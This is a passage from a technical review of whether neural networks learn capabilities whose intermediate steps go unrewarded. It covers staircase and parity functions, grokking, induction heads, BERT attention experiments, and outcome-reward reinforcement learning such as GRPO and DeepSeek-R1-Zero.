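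$$h_1 = z_1 z_2 z_3 \qquad\qquad h_2 = z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_2 z_3$$

The three bits are hidden among $n$ others. Linear methods, which cannot construct new features from the data, need at least on the order of $n^3$ examples to learn either function. A neural network can learn $h_2$, but not $h_1$, from a number of examples proportional to $n$. The first term of $h_2$ makes $z_1$ correlate with the answer, so the network learns to use $z_1$ first. Combining it with $z_2$ then lowers the error further, and adding $z_3$ lowers it again.

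A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new bit. In 2023 the same three researchers generalised this property to leap complexity. A function's leap is the largest number of new bits any term introduces, under the ordering that makes this number smallest.

| Function | New bits introduced by each term | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
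| $z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_3z_4$ | 1, 1, 2 | 2 |
| $z_1 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1, 2, 1 | 2 |
| $z_1z_2z_3$ | 3 | 3 |
| Parity of ten bits | 10 | 10 |

They conjectured that learning a function of leap $L$ takes about $n^{\max(L,2)}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $n = 100$, that is about 10,000 steps for a leap of 1 or 2, a million for a leap of 3 and $10^{20}$ for a leap of 10. The number of steps depends on the widest gap between rewarded terms and hardly at all on how many terms there are, much as the waiting time in the population models depends on how many unrewarded mutations must combine.

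Researchers have proved only parts of this picture. In 2021, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and three co-authors showed that networks with specially arranged sparse connections can learn staircase functions when trained by an unconventional method. The 2022 paper covers ordinary two-layer networks. It assumes that the input bits are random and independent, training uses each example once, the network is very wide, and the number of relevant bits stays fixed as $n$ grows. Under these conditions, the merged-staircase property is necessary for learning from a number of examples proportional to $n$. It is also sufficient, except in special cases where symmetries in the function stall training. The 2023 paper proves a version of the leap conjecture for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, with technical restrictions on how training runs. None of these theorems covers a transformer that learns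 from text.

The lower terms of a staircase function are part of the target, so learning each one improves the network's score on the target itself. In the walking experiments with POET, the useful components came from other tasks. The theorems do not cover that case directly, but the mechanism they describe only requires the training signal to reward the simpler components first.

Rewarded alternatives can also get in the way, as in the model by Ochs and Desai. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) explains that a network may never learn a complex feature if an easier one already predicts the answers well. Paren also trained two types of network on parity tasks in which about half of the bits were relevant. Transformers handled noisy answers better than simpler fully connected networks did, but had more trouble with long parities, even with plenty of data. The transformers had about 35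 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. It still suggests that the size of a manageable gap depends on the network as well as the task.

### Easier examples in place of rewarded steps

A change in the training examples can make parity learnable even if the scoring stays the same. Cornacchia and Mossel start with inputs in which most bits are +1. Suppose that each bit is +1 with probability $p$, so that its average is $m = 2p - 1$. The covariance between a single bit and the answer is then

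$$\text{Cov}(x_i, \chi_S) = m^{k-1}(1 - m^2) \text{ if bit } i \text{ is relevant, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For ordinary random inputs, $m$ is zero and so is the covariance. With ten relevant bits and $p = 0.95$, the covariance is $0.9^9 \times 0.19 \approx 0.07$ for each relevant bit, and about a thousand examples are enough to tell the relevant bits from the others. In 60% of these examples, all ten relevant bits are +1 and so is the answer. If exactly one relevant bit is −1, the answer is −1, but a −1 among the irrelevant bits doesn't affect it.

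A fully connected network trained only on such inputs does not learn the whole function. It can fit its training examples perfectly and still make many mistakes on ordinary inputs, which usually have similar numbers of +1s and −1s, because it has seen almost none like them. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore add a second stage of training on ordinary random inputs. They prove that a two-layer network trained this way, one layer at a time, can learn any parity with an even number of relevant bits. The computation required grows as a power of $n$ whose exponent does not grow with $k$. They also tested the method in experiments, including one with 20 relevant bits out of 100.

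Nobody tells the network which bits are relevant, and an answer earns credit only if it is right. Even so, the early examples in the curriculum reward the network for using the relevant bits one at a time. The scoring rule is all-or-nothing with or without the curriculum, so a developer who inspected only that rule would miss the difference that makes the task learnable with the curriculum. Checking a claim that training never rewarded an intermediate step therefore requires examining the training data as well as the scoring rule.

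The theorem assumes that someone can supply correctly labelled examples with any desired bias, whereas developers usually work from a fixed collection of data. Easy examples can also fail to help with harder ones. Cornacchia and Mossel describe functions that follow one parity when few bits are +1 and an unrelated parity when many are, so training on the first kind of input gives no information about the second. They prove that, for any fixed number of stages, the curriculum fails on some function of this kind. Text from the internet contains many simple cases, such as sums that need no carrying, alongside hard ones, but the theorem doesn't show how often the simple cases expose the components of a harder ability.

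### How evolution and gradient descent correspond

There are formal reasons to expect some results on evolution to apply to gradient descent. In the 2000s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical definition of evolvability. In his model, random changes produce variants of a function, and selection acts on how well each variant performs. A target function is evolvable if this process gets close to it with a population and a number of generations that grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Vitaly Feldman then proved that the evolvable targets are exactly those that a learner could find by measuring only how well candidate functions correlate with the right answers. No such learner can find parity in general, for the reason given above, so evolution in Valiant's model cannot either.

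Whitelam, Selin, Park and Tamblyn established a more direct link in 2021. Suppose that a computer adds a small random change to every weight of a network, and keeps the change only if the error falls. About half of the changes fail this test. If the random change to each weight has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the ones that pass have an average of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

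in the direction of steepest improvement, and their effects in all other directions average out to zero. Over many repetitions, mutation and selection therefore follow the same average path as a form of gradient descent.

The correspondence holds only for small changes to continuous weights. In Avida, a single new instruction can transform what a program does, and so carry it across a gap that has no gradual slope. Gradient descent follows slopes, but far more efficiently than evolution does. In a network with a million weights, the average accepted mutation moves less than a thousandth of its length in the best direction, whereas gradient descent calculates that direction from the batch. Gradient descent is therefore much better than evolution at exploiting faint partial credit, but it has no advantage when there is no partial credit to exploit.

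Ordinary training also lacks a population, and the rate at which populations cross valleys is proportional to population size $N$. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield warn against modelling a population as a single climber on a landscape, and treating a single model as a population is just as misleading.

Training a large network may require crossing fewer valleys, because the network can change in so many directions. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar effect in evolution, where allowing more variants at each position in a genome can open a way around a valley. But in one set of simulated landscapes, allowing more variants created more uphill paths to the highest peak while lowering the probability of reaching it. The number of possible routes is therefore weak evidence that a search will take one of them.

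The variety of training data is probably the most important difference for unrewarded steps. The EQU-only populations could be rewarded for only one function, whereas the text a language model learns to predict covers many tasks that may share components. Parity with random inputs is therefore a poor guide to what pretraining can achieve, although it remains a reasonable model of a task with an all-or-nothing score and no easier versions.

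The AI researcher Quintin Pope has criticised evolutionary analogies on broader grounds. In a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he responds to the idea that AI capabilities will leap suddenly because human capabilities once did. Evolution changes genes, which shape how a brain learns but do not store what it has learned. Before culture, most of what an individual learned was lost when it died. Culture let each generation build on the last, so human abilities grew much faster than human genes changed. AI training directly adjusts the weights that store a model's knowledge, so Pope argues that it has no similar bottleneck whose removal would cause a leap.

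This is a good reason not to predict a leap in AI from the human one. But Pope's criticism does not apply to the lower bound for parity, which is a theorem about gradient training and does not rely on any analogy with evolution. The number of generations a population needs to cross a valley, however, depends on population sizes and mutation rates that have no clear equivalent in a training run, so it can't be used to estimate how long a neural network would take.

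## Training experiments that look inside networks

Only experiments on networks can show how long a network takes to get from one rewarded step to the next when the steps between them go unrewarded. In some experiments, researchers track a precursor to a capability during training. In others, they reward the precursor, block it or supply it ready-made, and then see what happens to the capability that depends on it.

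### A task that networks failed without hints

The experiment in *Knowledge Matters* (Gülçehre and Bengio, 2016) is the closest match to Avida's EQU-only populations. Gülçehre and Bengio trained neural networks on small black-and-white images that each contained three Tetris-like shapes. The network had to answer whether all three were the same type. The shapes could be rotated by quarter turns or doubled in size, so the natural solution is to first recognise each shape and then compare them. Training scored only the final yes-or-no answer.

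The researchers also built a network in two parts. The first part processed each of the image's 64 blocks separately and passed a few numbers about each one to the second part, which produced the answer. In the version with hints, they began by training the first part to identify the shape in each block or mark the block as empty. The table shows the share of wrong answers on new images, where guessing would give 50%.

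| Learner | 20,000 training images | 40,000 | 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic network | 49.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| Two-part network without hints | 48.6% | 36.0% | 12.4% |
| Two-part network with hints | 30.7% | 3.1% | 0.01% |

Without hints, the generic network failed, but the two-part network improved with more data, and a larger, extensively tuned version of it got down to 6.7% error. However, the two-part design already gave the network some knowledge of the task.

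The network needed the hints only briefly. After one pass through 40,000 images with hints, the two-part network still got 39% of new images wrong. Gülçehre and Bengio then removed the hints, and the error fell to zero within 18 more passes. Once the first stage was roughly trained, rewarding only the final answer was enough to finish training it.

Two years later, *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (Ramapuram and Webb, 2018) showed that a small generic network could solve the same task without hints. The network had 98.5% fewer parameters than the larger network from the original study, and it got about 1% of answers wrong after training on the 80,000 images. The difference came from four routine improvements in training methods, such as better starting weights. A copy of one of the original networks also began to make progress, but only after more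 than 1,000 passes through the data. The early failures therefore reflected the training methods of the time and the length of the runs, which is a reason to be cautious about any claim that a network cannot learn something without intermediate rewards.

Ramapuram and Webb then made the task harder. In one version, an image contains eight symbols of up to four types, and the network must say whether they can all be paired off. ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, averaged 79% correct after 100 million examples. A network about a twentieth of its size got everything right, because its design adds up the evidence for each type of symbol across the whole image. As with the grid layout for multiplication, a suitable design made hints unnecessary. With 14 symbols of up to seven types, nothing they tried was fully accurate.

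Rewarding a step also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes a network that was scored both on its final output and on predicting the intermediate states of the procedure. Over 1,000 training steps, the output error fell quickly while the error on the intermediate states barely changed, so the network's answers improved without them.

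### Progress that the error does not show

In one variant of the shapes task, Gülçehre and Bengio replaced the pixels in each block with one of 80 codes. One of their networks did no better than chance for about 120 rounds of training, then solved the task. During such a plateau, the network could be searching at random until it happens on a solution, or it could be improving in ways the error does not reflect.

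Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested these explanations on parity problems with up to 30 bits, two to four of them relevant. Many types of network learned the task, usually after a long period at about 50% error followed by a rapid drop. If the networks had been searching blindly, some runs would have succeeded almost immediately, but none of a million did. The time a network needed depended mostly on its starting weights and little on which examples it saw. While the error stayed near 50%, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily.

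This seems to conflict with the fact that a learner who knows nine of ten relevant bits gains nothing. But a new network doesn't use nine bits and ignore the rest. It uses all of them a little, which leaves a faint signal. Take a single neuron that adds up $n$ bits with equal weights, passes on the total if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The size of the first change to weight $i$ depends on

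$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_i\,\chi_S(x) \cdot \mathbf{1}(x_1 + \dots + x_n \ge 0)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If bit $i$ is relevant, it cancels out of the parity and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. If it is irrelevant, it makes the product longer, at $k+1$ bits. A simple majority of the bits correlates better with the shorter product. With four relevant bits out of 31, $g_i$ has a size of about 0.0025 for the relevant bits and 0.0003 for the others. That is a ninefold difference, but it takes roughly 100,000 examples for the gap to match the random noise in the estimate.

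Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealised network in which the abruptness can be calculated. It splits the bits into $k$ groups with one relevant bit in each, takes a weighted sum of every group and multiplies the sums together. All weights start at 1. On average, only the weights on relevant bits change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With four groups, this gives

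$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^3, \qquad w(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-2t}}$$

so the weight shoots up as $t$ approaches one half. If each group has 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant ones add noise of about 10 to each sum, and the relevant bit stands out only when its weight is about that large. The table follows from the equation, with the noise treated as normally distributed.

| Share of the time to $t = ½$ | Weight on each relevant bit | Answers correct |
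|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 3.2 | 50.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 32 | 99.7% |

The weights grow from the start under a fixed rule, but accuracy barely moves for the first 90% of the time, and more than three quarters of the improvement comes in the last 1%. Every increase in a relevant weight lowers the quantity that training minimises, so the precursors here are faintly rewarded throughout rather than neutral. This signal weakens quickly as the number of relevant bits increases, as the lower bound for parity requires. In the experiments with larger numbers of bits, training times grew faster than the simple pattern predicted.

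### Delayed generalisation

A network can also get every training example right long before it can handle new ones. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a small transformer during the delay.

The task was addition that wraps around at 113, so that 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all of those correctly, but took around 10,000 passes through the data to generalise to the rest.

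By examining the finished network, the researchers found that it treats numbers as rotations around a circle. For each possible answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$, it computes a score that is approximately a weighted sum of

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right) \quad \text{for } k = 14,\ 35,\ 41,\ 42,\ 52$$

For 60 + 70 and $c = 17$, the bracket is 113, so all five cosines equal 1 and their sum is 5. For $c = 18$, the sum is about −2. The correct answer has the highest sum because it is the only one for which every cosine equals 1.

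Knowing which five frequencies mattered, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how well the network did using only those frequencies, and how well it did without them. This revealed three phases:

- **Up to pass 1,400:** the network memorised its training examples and made no use of the five frequencies.
- **From 1,400 to 9,400:** it built the rotation method and came to rely on it for the training examples, while its error on both old and new examples stayed flat.
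- **From 9,400 to 14,000:** it shed the memorised answers, and its error on new examples suddenly fell.

The network therefore had most of the new method before the visible jump. The old method was still distorting its answers.

The rotation method was a neutral precursor in terms of prediction error, because forming it made no difference to a training error that was already close to zero. But training also used weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. The sum of the squared weights fell as the rotation method formed, and the networks never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay probably drove the change. If so, training rewarded the precursor for its small weights, and the prediction error did not reflect that reward.

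The delay also depends on a shortage of data. With enough training examples, the errors on those examples and on new ones fell together, though still sharply.

### Induction heads and the parts they need

Language models have a well-studied component whose parts seem to be useful only in combination. A transformer contains many attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text as the tokens "Durs" and "ley", the induction head raises the probability of "ley" when "Durs" appears again.

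This takes two heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, adds a record of the preceding token to each token. The induction head then attends to a position where that record matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. Without the first head, the induction head has no way to identify which tokens followed an earlier "Durs".

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The drop in prediction error from the 50th token of a passage to the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Models with one layer, which cannot form induction heads because these require combining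 two heads in different layers, never made this gain.

The researchers then changed the design so that a head searching for a token also had access to a blend of that token and the one before it, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models made the gain and deeper models made it earlier than before, so the lack of a previous-token head had evidently prevented or delayed it.

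Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, examined the circuit in more detail in a two-layer transformer. The network's task was to look at two labelled images of handwritten characters and then label a third image that matched one of them. Labels were random in every example, so memorising them didn't help. The network first learned to pick one of the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time and then rose quickly to 99.99%.

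To find out what caused the jump, Singh and colleagues fixed some of the network's internal computations at their correct values from the start and trained only the rest. With the first layer's part fixed, the jump took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. They traced the jump to three parts: passing on the previous token, matching, and copying. When they trained one part and fixed the other two, copying developed smoothly and matching more or less smoothly.

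A toy model explains how smooth parts can produce a sudden whole. In its simplest form, three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ represent the strengths of the three parts, and the circuit works when their product reaches 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \text{speed at which } a \text{ grows} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three start at 0.1, $a$ grows at a rate of about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it grows at 0.9, which is 90 times faster, because the reward for each part depends on how much of the others exists. If $b$ were exactly zero, $a$ would get no reward, but a network's random starting weights usually contain a trace of every part, and gradient descent can strengthen all the traces at once. Mutation in Avida couldn't do this because an instruction was either present or absent.

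Singh and colleagues say that presumably neither head is useful for reducing error by itself. That is plausible for their artificial task, and it would make the parts almost neutral at first, but it is less convincing for ordinary text. The word after "York" is easier to predict given that the word before it was "New", so a previous-token head is probably rewarded somewhat even without an induction head. If so, it is a precursor that is rewarded for a different function. This argument is based on how text works, not on a measurement.

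Training does at least reward the completed circuit heavily, because many tokens can be predicted by copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), which describes a way to train models without scoring them on these tokens, reports that such tokens make up 31.7% of a training set of 41.7 billion.

### Heads that change their role

Some attention heads copy early in training and later do something more abstract. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of a task. If a prompt contains ten pairs of words and their opposites, followed by a new word, the function-vector heads carry something like the instruction "give the opposite". To identify these heads, the researchers scrambled the answers in such a prompt, inserted a head's typical output from intact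 prompts, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

Researchers followed seven models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads only at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up carrying tasks had earlier behaved like induction heads, and their copying score fell as their task-carrying score rose. The researchers never saw a head change in the other direction.

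In the finished models, induction heads, the simpler mechanism, hardly mattered for learning a task from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not also function-vector heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did far more. Inspecting only the finished model can therefore miss a precursor that has since changed or disappeared.

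If copying led to the more abstract mechanism, it is a good example of a differently rewarded precursor, because training would have rewarded copying before any function-vector heads existed. Yin and Steinhardt present this only as a conjecture. They also consider that these heads might do several jobs at once, with their copying scores falling as other jobs take over. Some function-vector heads never showed strong copying behaviour, so evidently not every head has to go through a copying stage. Yin and Steinhardt also did not prevent induction heads from forming to see whether the later mechanism would still appear. Covert's replays provided that kind of test for harmful mutations in Avida.

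### Blocking a precursor to grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran a blocking experiment on versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on words that are grammatically connected, such as a verb and its object. This pattern appeared abruptly, as prediction error dropped steeply. The model improved sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only after the pattern appeared.

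To test whether the second change depended on the first, the researchers added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between two grammatically connected words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the pattern and a negative one rewards it.

| Treatment of the attention pattern | Result |
|---|---|
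| Penalised throughout | The sharp improvement in grammar never came, and predictions were worse in the long run |
| Rewarded throughout | Predictions improved sooner but ended up worse |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | Predictions were better at 100,000 steps, but the advantage faded in longer runs |

The first result is strong evidence that BERT needs this pattern to handle complex grammar. It is weaker evidence that the pattern has to come first, because the permanent penalty also stops the model from using the pattern later. The experiment also differs from the EQU-only condition, in which the simpler functions were not rewarded but were not directly penalized either.

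The temporary penalty had a more surprising effect. While the penalty suppressed the pattern, BERT learned some other useful strategy sooner, at around step 6,000, and apparently benefited from it. An early reward for one precursor can therefore hold back another, much as a quick improvement can rule out a better combination of mutations. Models did worst when the penalty ended just as the other strategy was forming. A penalty that lasted longer blocked the grammatical pattern for a long time afterwards.

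Training almost certainly rewarded the grammatical attention pattern when it arose, because prediction error fell steeply at the same time. Training rewarded the model for guessing hidden words, and its ability to judge sentences followed from this. Chen and colleagues also found the abrupt changes using continuous measures, so pass-or-fail scoring did not create them.

### Sudden changes concealed in a smooth average

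The changes in BERT and the formation of induction heads were large enough to see in the overall prediction error. Most are not. The overall error is an average over many kinds of prediction:

$$\bar{L}(t) = \sum_i f_i\, L_i(t)$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that depend on skill $i$ and $L_i$ is the error on those tokens. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and that the model's probability for the right token there jumps from 0.01 to 0.5. The error on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.69, but the average falls by only 0.00004. Many such jumps at different times would add up to a smooth curve.

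Olsson and colleagues make the same point about arithmetic, which would barely show on the overall curve when it appeared. They broke the average down by token for the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. As induction heads formed, the model became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name it had already seen. It became worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. Gains and losses like these partly cancel out in an average.

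The share $f_i$ also determines how strongly training rewards a skill, because the gradient of the average weights each skill's gradient by that share. A rare skill is therefore hard to see in the average and weakly rewarded, unless it uses components already learned for other skills. A smooth curve is no evidence that a model's abilities are developing smoothly, or that a particular ability has no precursors yet.

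### Faint rewards and larger models

None of these experiments found a network building a complex capability from strictly neutral parts. The parity weights received a faint reward throughout, and the rotation method probably grew because of weight decay. The grammatical attention pattern was rewarded because it helped predict words, and so was copying before some heads changed their role. The parts of the induction circuit in Singh and colleagues' artificial task came closest to neutral, but their reward grew as soon as the other parts began to form. A flat error curve in a network is therefore much weaker evidence of unrewarded steps than a neutral mutation in Avida, where researchers could compare a program's fitness directly with its parent's.

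It is less clear how much of this carries over to the largest models. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in every model they examined with at least two layers, but they removed heads only in the small ones. They had about 15 saved checkpoints for each large model, too few to tell exactly what came first. A mechanism's importance can also change with model size. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, with 70 million parameters, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for learning from examples, and the gap between them appeared only in larger models.

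The method that worked best on modular addition is also hard to scale. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand a one-layer network trained on a single task, and they could define their measures of progress only after finding the finished mechanism. Even then, the measures did not predict when the jump would come.

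## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward is the stage of language model training most similar to the EQU-only condition in Avida, in which no population earned the reward.

### How the training works

The method needs tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems with a known result or programs that must pass a set of tests. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In GRPO, a widely used algorithm for it, the model attempts each question several times. If the $G$ attempts in a group earn rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$, attempt $i$ gets an "advantage" of

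$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a right attempt more strongly when right attempts are rare.

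If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that this happens with probability $(1-p)^G$ when each of $G$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three algorithms besides GRPO that also learn nothing from a question without a correct attempt.

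This problem can disappear suddenly, as in a task of ten independent steps. If the model has a 0.5 chance of getting each step right, it completes the task about once in 1,024 tries, so a group of 64 attempts contains a success only about 6% of the time.

| Chance of getting each step right | Groups of 16 with at least one success | Groups of 64 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 625 million | 1 in 156 million |
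| 0.5 | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | Nearly all |

In practice, most or all of a model's attempts can go unrewarded. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not do the task at all. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), 83% of a small Llama model's attempts at programming exercises received no reward. *POPE* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a model keeps improving on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

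A model can learn to solve a question that it has failed on every previous attempt, because training on other questions changes the same weights. For example, it may learn to keep track of intermediate results on short problems and then use that skill on long ones.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples. In each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Simple rules rewarded it equally for a correct final answer and for using markers to separate its reasoning from the answer. Nothing scored the reasoning itself, although the prompt told the model to reason before answering.

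Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest a model is checking its work, such as "mistake", "verify" and "retry", and found that they became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

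Part of this abruptness may come from DeepSeek doubling the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. DeepSeek reports that accuracy and response length both jumped as a result. The spikes in the use of "wait" began around the same time.

R1-Zero received no separate reward for checking its work, but it got some answers right from the start, so it is a poor test of whether a model can learn without ever earning a reward. If every AIME problem had been equally hard, its initial success rate of 15.6% would have meant that 93% of groups of 16 answers contained at least one correct answer. On the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems, the model was already right about 55% of the time near the start of training. Checking its work could therefore lead to a reward from the beginning, whenever it turned a wrong answer into a right one.

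### Behaviours that the base models already had

That explanation requires the model to check its work occasionally before reinforcement learning begins. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this by giving 500 MATH questions to six base models, which have had only pretraining. Nearly all of them sometimes reflected on their work. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point of R1-Zero, wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" mid-solution.

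Liu and colleagues also questioned how much the growth in reflection and length had to do with better reasoning. For nearly half of the questions they examined, R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it. Some of the growth in length may come from the training algorithm, GRPO, which divides each attempt's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore receives a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens does. This favours long wrong answers, even though the developers specified a reward for correct answers only. When the researchers removed the division, responses still lengthened as rewards rose, but wrong answers became much shorter than under ordinary GRPO.

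A model's pretraining data can matter more to the outcome of reinforcement learning than its score beforehand. Liu and colleagues gave a small Llama model extra pretraining on mathematics, then applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to each version. The table shows average scores on five sets of maths problems.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
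| The same, with more mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| The same, with mathematical text and then solved problems | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The version that scored lowest before training had the highest score afterward. The prompt format probably explains its low initial score, since another model in the study averaged 38% when given bare questions and almost zero when the same questions were put in the R1-Zero format. As with potentiation in Avida, the test score before training poorly predicted what training would produce.

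### Seeding the behaviours

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, went further and supplied the behaviours to a model that lacked them. Their task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

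Even before reinforcement learning, Qwen was much more likely than Llama to check results, abandon a failing approach, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions showing these behaviours, then ran reinforcement learning again. In another version of the experiment, they rewrote mathematical web pages that contained the behaviours and added them to Llama's pretraining.

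| What Llama saw before reinforcement learning | Result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text of the same length | 30–35% |
| Solutions with the behaviours | Similar to Qwen or better |
| Solutions with the behaviours but wrong answers | The same as with correct solutions |
| Web pages with the behaviours | Similar to Qwen |
| Web pages without them | Limited improvement |

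The wrong-answer condition is the most informative because Llama could not have learned correct solutions from those examples. The gain must have come from the way the solutions were worked through. Reinforcement learning then kept the useful behaviours. When Llama had seen all four, training strengthened checking and backtracking, and weakened setting subgoals and working backwards.

This is the same kind of evidence as Covert's replays, because the researchers changed the starting point and kept the later rewards the same. The behaviours greatly raised the chance of improvement on this game, but they may not be necessary in general, since even the unprepared Llama learned something, and the experiment covered only one puzzle and small models.

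### New abilities or more reliable ones

If a model already has the behaviours, reinforcement learning might only make it use them more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems.

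The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

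A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises the rate for A to 90% but lowers the rate for B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had answered correctly. Their evidence that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions is weaker, because it comes from two problems and relies on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a model. Because perplexity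 is an average, a single decisive token that the base model gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a model can gain new abilities even while its pass@256 falls, because training too long on problems it can already solve lowers the score whatever else it learns. The researchers separately tracked problems the base model could not solve, and some became solvable during training. When they trained only on problems that went unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

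Another reply is that much more training might change the result, a possibility Yue and colleagues had left open. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a prolonged-training method called ProRL extended what a model could solve on puzzles where the base model did poorly.

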